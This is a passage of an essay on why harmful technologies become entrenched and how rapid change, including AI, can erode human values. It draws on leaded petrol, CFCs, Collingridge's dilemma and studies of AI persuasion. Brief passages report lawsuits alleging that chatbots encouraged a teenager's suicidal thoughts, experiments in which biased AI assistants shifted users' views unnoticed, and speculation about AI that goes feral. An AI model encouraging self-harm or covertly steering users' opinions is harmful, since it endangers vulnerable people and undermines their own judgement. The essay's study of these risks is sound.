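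Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors worked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without AI.

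The fall may have had other causes, because the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems help doctors find more adenomas, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well. The study included far more colonoscopies from the second period (1,382) than from the first, so the doctors may also have been busier. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for months and then have all of them work without it. Until someone runs such a test, a hospital that adopts the technology can reduce the risk by having its doctors do some colonoscopies unaided and tracking the results.

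### Companion chatbots in court and in law

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. The judge had to assume for this ruling that the allegations were true, so it did not establish that the app had caused the death. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, which left the question of cause undecided.

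The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

Companies and legislators acted before a court had decided what caused these deaths. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A New York law that took effect the same month requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A California law that took effect in January 2026 has similar requirements. For children, it also requires reminders every three hours to take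 a break, and measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it could amount to a total ban for minors.

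## Why harmful technologies are hard to withdraw

A harmful technology often becomes harder to withdraw during the years it takes to discover the harm. Few companies can withdraw a harmful product as quickly as OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923 and was still sold at some filling stations in the world until 2021, although scientists had warned against it almost from the start.

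### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the control dilemma, also called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people know too little about a new technology's consequences to justify controlling it, but that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge thought mistakes were unavoidable and did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people could find quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe several ways he proposed to do this, such as keeping several technologies in use so that society doesn't depend on any one of them, and favoring technologies with low fixed costs when nobody can tell how much a mistake would cost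 to fix.

Collingridge also favoured many small units over a few large ones. Suppose a country needs 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity. It could build one huge power station, or 20 small ones a few at a time. If engineers find a design fault in the third small station, they can still change the other 17. This flexibility means giving up economies of scale. He thought planners underrated flexibility, and his examples included nuclear power, tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

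Genus and Stirling are largely sympathetic to Collingridge, and complain that many writers cite his dilemma while ignoring his remedies. But they point out that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over powerful companies and governments. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may require fast, large-scale change. Other critics object that he treated technology and society as too separate. Engineers, users and officials shape a technology throughout its development, so there may be many chances to influence it after its effects start to become clear and before it is entrenched.

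Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, considers the dilemma real but overstated. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, because "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Regulators who know what a factory burns can predict much of its pollution, however novel its products. They still usually act late, for example after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but they tend to catch up. Parson adds that this counts as success only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

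### What makes a technology entrenched

The simplest reason a harmful technology stays in use is that its owners have already paid for it. Suppose an old machine costs £100 a year, of which £40 is the purchase price spread over its life and £60 is running costs. A cleaner machine would cost £80 a year in total. A new buyer would choose the cleaner machine, but someone who already owns the old one would keep it until it wears out, because running it costs only £60 a year.

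A technical choice can last much longer when pieces of equipment have to fit one another. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The engineer George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers have preferred a wider one. None of the early track or rolling stock is still in use, but the gauge has lasted because new wheels have to fit the existing track, and new track has to fit the existing wheels and the neighbouring railways.

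Alternatives also fall behind because engineers put their effort into the technology people are using. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) suggests that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if they had been developed as much. It cites a 1970 study for NASA which concluded that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. Nobody can be sure, because no manufacturer spent the following decades improving steam cars.

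Companies and workers who depend on a technology will defend it. They usually have more at stake individually than the people it harms, and they are easier to organise. Products can also go on doing harm after sales stop, as asbestos does in old buildings. If sales of a refrigerator stop and owners scrap a twentieth of the original number each year, half will still be running ten years later.

### How chance can fix an inferior technology

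Arthur's model shows how a technology can become entrenched before anybody knows whether it is the best one. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Initially, people of type R prefer A and people of type S prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps because manufacturers learn from experience.

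For example, suppose A is initially worth 10 to an R and 5 to an S, while B is worth 5 to an R and 8 to an S. Each adoption of A adds 2 to its value for everyone who arrives later, and each adoption of B adds 4. B is the better technology in the long run, because after three adoptions each, B would be worth more than A to both types. The table shows the same six people arriving in two different orders.

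| Arrival | First order | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Second order | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | S | 5 | 8 | B |
| 2 | R | 12 | 5 | A | S | 5 | 12 | B |
| 3 | S | 9 | 8 | A | R | 10 | 13 | B |
| 4 | S | 11 | 8 | A | R | 10 | 17 | B |
| 5 | R | 18 | 5 | A | S | 5 | 24 | B |
| 6 | S | 15 | 8 | A | R | 10 | 25 | B |

In the first order, two early R types improve A just enough that the first S type chooses it, and so does everyone afterwards. The six people receive a total value of 75, compared with 99 in the second order. If each newcomer is equally likely to be either type, the first two will both be R types a quarter of the time, so the inferior technology wins at least that often.

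Correcting the choice also becomes expensive in this example. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would have persuaded the third person to choose B. After six adoptions of A, the next S would need a subsidy of more than 9 and the next R more than 17, and both amounts rise by 2 with each further adoption.

In Arthur's version, A and B improve at the same rate for a given type of person, which makes the odds easy to calculate. A wins permanently once its lead reaches U, enough to convert the S types, and B wins permanently once its lead reaches L, enough to convert the R types. If both types are equally common, A wins with probability L/(L + U). For example, if A needs a lead of two and B a lead of four, A wins two times in three.

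The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company owning B would not let A win. In the example, the company could win over the first two R types with discounts slightly above 5 and 1, then recover the money from later customers. Puffert replied that people can rarely foresee how much a new technology will improve, so the market may settle on one technology before anyone knows which discount would be worth offering.

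Evidence that markets get stuck with much worse products is also disputed. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, and he cited a report that typists were 35 per cent faster on the Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis found that experiments showing a large advantage for Dvorak were unreliable, and cited other studies that found an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most.

Their objection is weaker when a technology harms bystanders, because the model includes only each technology's value to the person adopting it. Even buyers and sellers with perfect foresight could settle on a product that poisons other people.

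### Leaded petrol

In 1921 a General Motors team under the engineer Thomas Midgley discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, a form of uneven burning that limited engine power. The danger to factory workers became obvious soon after sales began. In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became disoriented and then violently insane, and six died. Around the same time, another 11 workers died at General Motors and DuPont plants.

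The wider danger was also foreseeable. Needleman and Gee note in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that people had recognised lead's effects on the nervous system since Roman times. In April 1925, Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech.

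The manufacturer suspended sales, and in May the US Public Health Service held a one-day hearing where many experts warned of likely health effects. A government-appointed committee then studied garage workers and drivers for several months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and recommended that the government fund further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the government did not fund the research.

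The industry paid for most of the research on the health effects of leaded gasoline. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati financed by companies that made or sold the lead additive. He argued that some lead in the body was natural and that amounts below a certain threshold were harmless. Collingridge called the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem", and Genus and Stirling note that Kehoe's work led to a mistaken safety limit. In *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2005) argues that the industry ignored early warnings and financed scientists who were willing to support it.

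Kehoe's conclusions went largely unchallenged until 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their bodies would naturally contain. The levels Kehoe had treated as normal were the result of widespread pollution. According to Kovarik, 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

Alternatives to leaded petrol had existed from the beginning. BBC News' *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* points out that ethyl alcohol prevented engine knock about as well as lead did. But alcohol had to make up a substantial part of the fuel, while a few millilitres of the lead additive could treat a gallon. General Motors also held patents on the additive, whereas anyone could distil alcohol.

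The American phase-out of leaded petrol began in the 1970s, partly because car makers were introducing catalytic converters to reduce other pollution, and lead ruined the platinum in them. The Environmental Protection Agency worried that somebody might invent a converter that lead did not damage, so in December 1973 it also issued limits based on health. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, emphasise how much the agency relied on independent research when they drafted those limits. The industry challenged the limits in court and lost. As sales of leaded petrol fell, the average level of lead in Americans' blood dropped by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980.

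Converters also helped unleaded petrol replace leaded petrol. Every new car that needed unleaded petrol gave filling stations another reason to sell it, and old cars that used leaded petrol gradually wore out. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Europe phased it out mostly between 1998 and 2005. Elsewhere it lasted longer, partly because companies kept selling the additive. In 2010 one of the last producers, Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, after a long campaign led by the United Nations Environment Programme. Many small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

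In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated how much childhood lead exposure had lowered Americans' IQ. They took children's blood lead levels from national surveys, which began measuring them in 1976, and estimated earlier levels from sales of leaded petrol, which closely tracked blood levels in the years with survey data. They used earlier studies to convert these levels into lost IQ points, then added up the losses for everyone alive in 2015. The total was about 824 million points, or 2.6 per person, with losses of up to about six points for people born in the late 1960s.

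This figure is an estimate of the damage from all childhood lead exposure, including lead from paint, pipes and food cans. It also depends on observational studies of children with different blood lead levels, who may have differed in other ways. But it leaves out adults' deaths from heart and kidney disease, which *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* also attributes to leaded petrol.

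Leaded petrol passes the delay test, although ignorance explains only part of what went wrong. In 1925, it had been on the market for just two years, sales had already stopped, and Henderson had described the danger fairly accurately. Control was easy and there was already good reason to wait, so Collingridge's dilemma fits the 1960s better than 1925. Officials lacked proof that small doses were harmful, but they let sales resume without ensuring that independent researchers would look for it. A pause without that research might only have postponed the harm.

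### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. Refrigerators then used chemicals such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were barely toxic and did not burn, and manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and foam. Waiting until scientists understood the danger of CFCs would have meant keeping the poisonous refrigerants for more than 40 years.

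In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it in another reaction and can repeat the process, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

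The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but use in refrigeration and foam continued. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply each spring. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had established that CFCs were the cause. The treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the limits, and industrialised countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

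Substitutes made these targets achievable. Spray cans could use other propellants or a pump, so countries could start there while chemists worked on refrigerants. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could supply alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Few companies made CFCs, so governments could control production at the factories without inspecting hundreds of millions of refrigerators. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made it harder for producers to move there.

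Measurements helped countries phase out CFCs both before and after the Montreal Protocol. CFCs have no significant natural source, so scientists knew that those in the air came from industry. British researchers had also measured Antarctic ozone since the 1950s. In 2018 an American monitoring network reported that the concentration of one CFC was falling more slowly than it would have if nobody were producing it. Other scientists traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

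### Why governments acted faster on CFCs

*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes leaded petrol and CFCs as the same error, because people adopted both widely without regard to possible consequences. Governments agreed a treaty on CFCs 13 years after the first warning, but the United States did not limit lead in petrol to protect health until nearly half a century after Henderson's speech.

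Familiarity with the danger cannot explain the difference. Parson finds that regulators usually struggle most with newly discovered ways of causing harm, such as ozone depletion. Lead was a well-known poison, although its effects at low doses were not well understood. The number of producers does not explain the difference either, since only a few companies made the lead additive.

Control of the research is a better explanation. Universities and public agencies did much of the ozone research, and CFC manufacturers could dispute the results but not stop others from checking them. For decades, hardly anyone outside the industry studied low-level lead exposure, and Kehoe had no unpolluted population for comparison.

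The companies' prospects differed too. A CFC manufacturer could hope to sell the replacement, and a global treaty would oblige its competitors to switch at the same time. Refiners could replace lead by changing how they made petrol, which left the additive's makers with much less to sell. The ozone hole also alarmed the public more than the loss of a few IQ points from lead, which couldn't be seen in any one child. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

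CFCs already released remain a problem, because some last about a century in the atmosphere, and scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until around the 2060s. Hydrofluorocarbons, introduced as replacements, do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce their use.

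## How rapid development can erode human values

People could recognise the damage from leaded petrol and CFCs, such as lead poisoning in children, by standards they already held. Other technologies are harder to judge because they can change what people care about or weaken the customs and institutions that protect it. Value erosion is the loss of things people have good reason to value, caused by pressure or speed rather than considered choice. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* credits the term to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who used it for a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential through competition. The definition used here is broader and includes smaller or repairable losses.

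Competition can penalise people for keeping a value, new conditions can make old values a poor guide, and events can move faster than people can think about them. A technology can also change the standards people judge it by, and institutions may stop serving people they no longer need. Support for these ideas comes mostly from argument and history, and the relevant experiments cover weeks or months rather than generations.

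### Erosion and legitimate moral change

Values have always changed. Danaher points out in *Axiological Futurism* that most societies once treated slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men, and that this view lost its dominance only in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Anyone who worries about value erosion therefore needs a way to distinguish it from moral progress, but the obvious criteria all have exceptions.

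One criterion for whether a change in values is erosion is whether people would endorse it after careful reflection, but the answer depends on whom one asks. Many slave owners in 1800 could have reflected at length and still rejected abolition, while people who grew up under a totalitarian government might sincerely endorse the values it taught them. A contributor to the online discussion *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* observes that the same change can count as corruption in one ethical system and improvement in another.

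Another criterion is that nobody coerced or manipulated people into the change. That disqualifies the totalitarian government, but it would also disqualify the end of American slavery, which took a civil war. Free choice also doesn't guarantee that people welcome the result. Nobody forced American students to join TikTok, yet most users in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment would have preferred a world without it.

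Reversibility is an attractive criterion because it leaves room to correct mistakes. But countries put rights in their constitutions to make them hard to remove, and few people would want the abolition of slavery to be easier to undo. A change can also be reversible in theory but permanent in practice. For example, the grandchildren of a language's last fluent speakers may have dictionaries and recordings but not want to learn it.

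These criteria work better as warning signs than as definitions. The case for calling a change erosion is strongest when people would regard it as a loss by both the standards they held before it and those they hold after it. This test is demanding, and it misses losses so complete that nobody regrets them afterwards.

### How competition can eliminate costly values

Assadi describes an "evolutionary future" as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change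 the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had decided on it.

A small disadvantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose 90 per cent of an economy belongs to people who hold some value, such as refusing to work on a day of rest, and keeping it costs them 2 percentage points of growth a year. Let s₀ be their initial share, c the yearly cost and t the number of years. If nobody changes their mind, their share after t years is:

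s(t) = s₀ / (s₀ + (1 − s₀)eᶜᵗ)

With s₀ = 0.9, c = 0.02 and t = 100, the share falls to about 55 per cent. The decline speeds up before it slows down, so the early figures can look reassuring.

| Years | Share if the value costs 2 points a year | Share if it costs 0.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 88% |
| 100 | 55% | 85% |
| 200 | 14% | 77% |
| 300 | 2% | 67% |

The people who keep the value need not become poorer. If their part of the economy grows by 1 per cent a year and everyone else's by 3 per cent, theirs will be 2.7 times its original size after a century. They lose out only if a smaller share of the economy means less control over land, laws or whatever else they need to live as they wish.

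Persuasion can also stop the decline. If 1 per cent of the people without the value adopt it each year, the share of people who hold it stops falling at half, where the conversions offset the growth disadvantage. At 2 per cent a year, the value spreads to nearly everyone despite that disadvantage. A law can also stop the decline by imposing the same restriction on everybody, as a compulsory day of rest does.

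The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument much further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a world in which digital minds that spent time on play, art or friendship lost out to those that only worked. In the extreme case, if conscious experience gave no competitive advantage, a rich and busy civilisation might contain no conscious beings. Bostrom thought that preventing such outcomes would probably require global coordination.

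People can choose which traits they select for, however. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on evolution and AI, compares the development of AI systems to the domestication of animals. Breeders have produced docile dogs by choosing which ones to breed, and AI companies can similarly favour obedient systems, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. The paper accepts that AI systems which "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. The comparison is less reassuring about human values, because a company that selects obedient systems may still have to abandon scruples that put it at a disadvantage to its rivals.

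Modern societies also keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions the restrictions that many countries place on nuclear power, although it is generally safer than fossil fuels. He suspects that societies may not always be free to keep such practices. They can do so now because people live far above subsistence and because technology changes too quickly for any set of practices to stay advantageous long enough to take over. In the example above, if the value put its holders at a disadvantage of 2 points a year for only 20 years, their share would fall no further than 86 per cent. Rapid development can therefore protect values from this kind of selection, but the pressure could return if technological progress slowed.

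Assadi sees three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a military advantage for defenders so large that a community could ignore its competitors. If such a future is certain without any of them, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent. Someone who gave each a 50 per cent chance of being absent, even if the others were absent too, would have to accept a probability of at least 12.5 per cent. The calculation is useful for checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent, but there is little evidence for the inputs.

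### Old values in unfamiliar conditions

A moral rule can depend on circumstances that nobody thought to mention because they had never changed. For most of history, people gave up little privacy by walking down a street, because following one person all day required another person to spend the day doing it. Cameras with face recognition remove the need for that labor. Sandberg notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that finding somebody in real time is very different from a slow bureaucratic search. Someone who still applies the old rule, that what happens in public is not private, would now allow a government to record everybody's movements.

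Future technology could strain more basic principles. "One person, one vote" would no longer be a fair rule if a candidate's supporters could make a thousand copies of themselves the night before an election. If digital minds ever had a claim to vote, people would have to decide what purpose the rule serves before they could apply it.

Human judgement could fail in two ways that machine learning systems do. A program that learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs may fail at night, which engineers call distributional shift. It may also fail because someone has searched for an image that fools it, called an adversarial example. A company that tests thousands of versions of an app and keeps whichever holds people's attention longest is similarly searching for weaknesses in their self-control, even if none of its engineers thinks of the work that way.

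Searching for ways to manipulate people is easier than defending against them. A manipulator can measure success by checking whether people have adopted the desired opinion or bought the product. Anyone building a defence has to distinguish manipulation from good information and honest argument, which also change people's minds. Blocking all outside influence would prevent manipulation but also keep people from learning that they were wrong.

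The comparison with machine learning is limited because a photograph either contains a pedestrian or doesn't, whereas people don't agree on which values are correct. People can also notice that they are confused and stop to think. They may reject a theory that justifies a massacre because the conclusion horrifies them, or use reasoning to correct a prejudiced gut reaction. Human reasoning has coped well with conditions very unlike those in which it evolved. But checking intuition and reasoning against each other takes time, and it works less well when both are wrong in the same direction.

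### When events move faster than deliberation

Computers have become much faster, but people still need about as long as before to understand an unfamiliar problem, argue about it and agree. Sandberg distinguishes two results of this mismatch. In a "cybernetic gap", a system changes too fast for its controllers to keep up, as when automated traders move a market within milliseconds. In an "ethical gap", people cannot decide quickly enough what goals the system should have. They then have to act without a policy, a situation the philosopher James Moor called a policy vacuum.

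Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which Sandberg considers just long enough for the leaders to telephone each other. It takes about five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi. If somebody launched a missile by accident, the leaders of India and Pakistan might have no time to consult their own advisers, let alone each other, whatever they thought about the morality of retaliation.

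Ordinary moral questions can take years to settle. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in Britain in 1978. The government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, which reported in 1984, and in 1990 Parliament passed a law allowing research on human embryos up to 14 days old. Twelve years was slow, but relatively few clinics offered the treatment in the 1980s, so the country could discuss it before millions of people depended on the answer. ChatGPT, by contrast, had about 500 million users within two and a half years of its launch.

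People can speed up rules for problems they have foreseen. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit breakers that automatically halt trading when prices move too far. Sandberg warns that such rules can create a false sense of security, because they let through any danger their designers did not describe. He also argues that societies rely on layers that change at different speeds. Fashions change quickly, laws more slowly and constitutions more slowly still, which lets people at each layer observe and correct what happens below. If the lower layers move too fast, the upper ones stop providing meaningful control.

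Sandberg suggests that people and organisations have a "change budget", the amount of change they can absorb in a given period without losing what matters about them. If a town's shops close over 40 years, its residents may find other places to meet. If the same shops close in three years, the residents may lose touch before they find those places. The idea is plausible, but nobody has a good way to measure such a budget, so it is hard to predict when a society will exceed it.

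Deliberation can be quick. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone loss. They already agreed that skin cancer and crop damage were bad, so they had to settle only the facts and who would pay. Time pressure is more serious when people have not yet worked out what they value, as with how to treat embryos, because they cannot settle that question by taking more measurements.

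### How technology changes moral standards

The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues use the term "techno-moral change" for the ways technology and morality alter each other. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list several ways this happens. A technology can give people new options, make an old option cheaper, or change who has power over whom. For example, before prenatal tests existed, nobody could blame parents for not finding out about a genetic condition. Once a test is cheap and common, parents may have to justify declining it, even if they would have preferred never to face the decision.

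The mechanical ventilator is a well-documented case. Until the 1950s, doctors generally treated a person as dead when the heart and breathing had permanently stopped. A person whose brain had stopped working would soon stop breathing, so there was rarely any need to ask which organ mattered. Ventilators could keep such a patient's heart beating. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients in this condition, which they called "beyond coma".

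In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat permanent loss of brain function as death. Its reasons were that keeping these patients on ventilators burdened families, hospitals and other patients who needed the beds, and that the old definition caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant only the year before. American states began to change their laws in 1970, and a model law of 1981 recognised death under either the old definition or the new one.

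The philosopher Hans Jonas objected at the time that the need for organs should not influence the definition of death. His objection had merit, because one of the committee's reasons concerned what other people could gain from the patient. But most of the values involved survived. Doctors still believed they must not kill one patient to save another, and disagreed about whether a patient in this condition was alive. The change also followed open debate and left some room for dissent. New Jersey, for example, allows people to reject the brain standard on religious grounds. By the criteria of reflection, freedom and reversibility, this looks more like legitimate moral change than erosion, although families in the 1950s and 1960s had to face the question before anyone had an answer.

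Ventilators raised the same new question in both countries but did not determine the answer, and Japan answered it differently for almost 30 years. A disputed heart transplant in 1968 made the Japanese public suspicious, and Parliament did not accept brain death for organ donation until 1997.

Techno-moral change complicates the delay test. Deciding whether people should have adopted a technology later requires a standard for comparing the outcomes, and the technology may have changed that standard. Suppose a generation grows up with constant location tracking and sees nothing wrong with it. Their approval might show that the earlier worries were exaggerated, or that people lost something they can no longer appreciate. Danaher recommends studying possible changes in values beforehand by working out a range of scenarios rather than trying to predict a single future. This would at least leave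 a record of what people thought they were giving up.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People can also lose what they value without changing their minds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives the people in charge a reason to keep others healthy, educated and fairly content. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to manage without it.

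Rapid AI development could weaken the economy's dependence on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A shop supplies coffee because customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, workers might have no other tasks to move to, and their wages, spending and leverage from striking would shrink together. A general strike is a serious threat when workers produce most of what a country makes, but it would matter little if they produced 5 per cent.

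This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards AI, much as it does in a technology race. They add that AI systems are easier to copy than human experts and currently face fewer rules and taxes than employees. Expectations could speed up the process. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, which gives employers another reason to rely on AI even before it matches the best human translators.

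A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might become richer but lose their say over what the economy is for. In the worst outcome, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. These outcomes go well beyond what most people would understand as value erosion, but they could begin in the same way, with decisions that each seem reasonable to the person making them.

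Oil states offer a rough comparison because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government across 113 countries. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for growing dependence on oil or minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive the loss of some economic dependence on citizens. But even the richest oil state needs soldiers, officials and teachers, so no existing country tests the case that most worries Kulveit and colleagues.

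Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also form unions, boycott products, elect different governments and sometimes riot, and he thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Expectations can also work against AI. He compares their effect to that of a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. People who expect AI to take their jobs may fight it long before it can, and he argues that the most serious disruption may come from such reactions as well as from AI itself.

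Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they doubt it would succeed, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. The disagreement is largely about timing. Workers and voters have the most power to resist at the beginning, when they have the least evidence that they need to. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, made harder because the people who would have to correct the mistake are losing power.

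### Experiments on AI and opinions

Researchers can test one small part of these arguments by checking whether AI systems change what their users think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant that suggested text either for or against social media. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for the view in its suggestions. Their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted towards that view.

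In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, and warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. Writing with the assistant also influenced people more than simply reading the same kind of suggestions. Krügel and colleagues (2023) gave 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced their moral judgements, and they underestimated how much.

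Because these researchers assigned the advice at random, they have good evidence that it caused the shifts. But they tested each person briefly, on a question that person may not have cared much about, with an assistant that never changed sides. Ordinary users also read newspapers and argue with friends, and may use several AI systems that disagree. Someone who rates social media a little more favourably after writing about it has changed an opinion, which is much easier to change than a commitment to honesty or to one's family.

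Some effects of AI persuasion last for weeks. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that about 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model, which offered evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome this change, including many of the participants who changed their minds.

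None of these experiments demonstrates lasting value erosion. Researchers would need to follow people for years, compare them with others who used AI less for reasons unrelated to their values, and find that the heavier users had given up values without good reason. They could also ask people at the start which values they would be sorry to lose, then show them their answers later. Such a study could distinguish people who had reconsidered a value from people who had simply stopped acting on it. It would have to begin before nearly everyone used AI heavily.

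### Would slower change protect better values?

The history of moral change is a reason to be modest about present values, and so to keep some ability to revise them. Most people are glad that their ancestors failed to preserve slavery or public torture. Protecting the values people have now may therefore seem arbitrary, but this history does not show that change is usually good, because people judge the change by the values it produced.

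Slowing or controlling change could also preserve bad values. Value lock-in occurs when a society's guiding values stop changing or become almost impossible to change. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that building AI systems to follow today's values could make today's moral errors permanent, including indifference to severe suffering. A government in 1800 with perfectly obedient AI might have enforced slavery for centuries. Such a system could be disastrous even if it passed every technical test, because it would do exactly what its owners intended.

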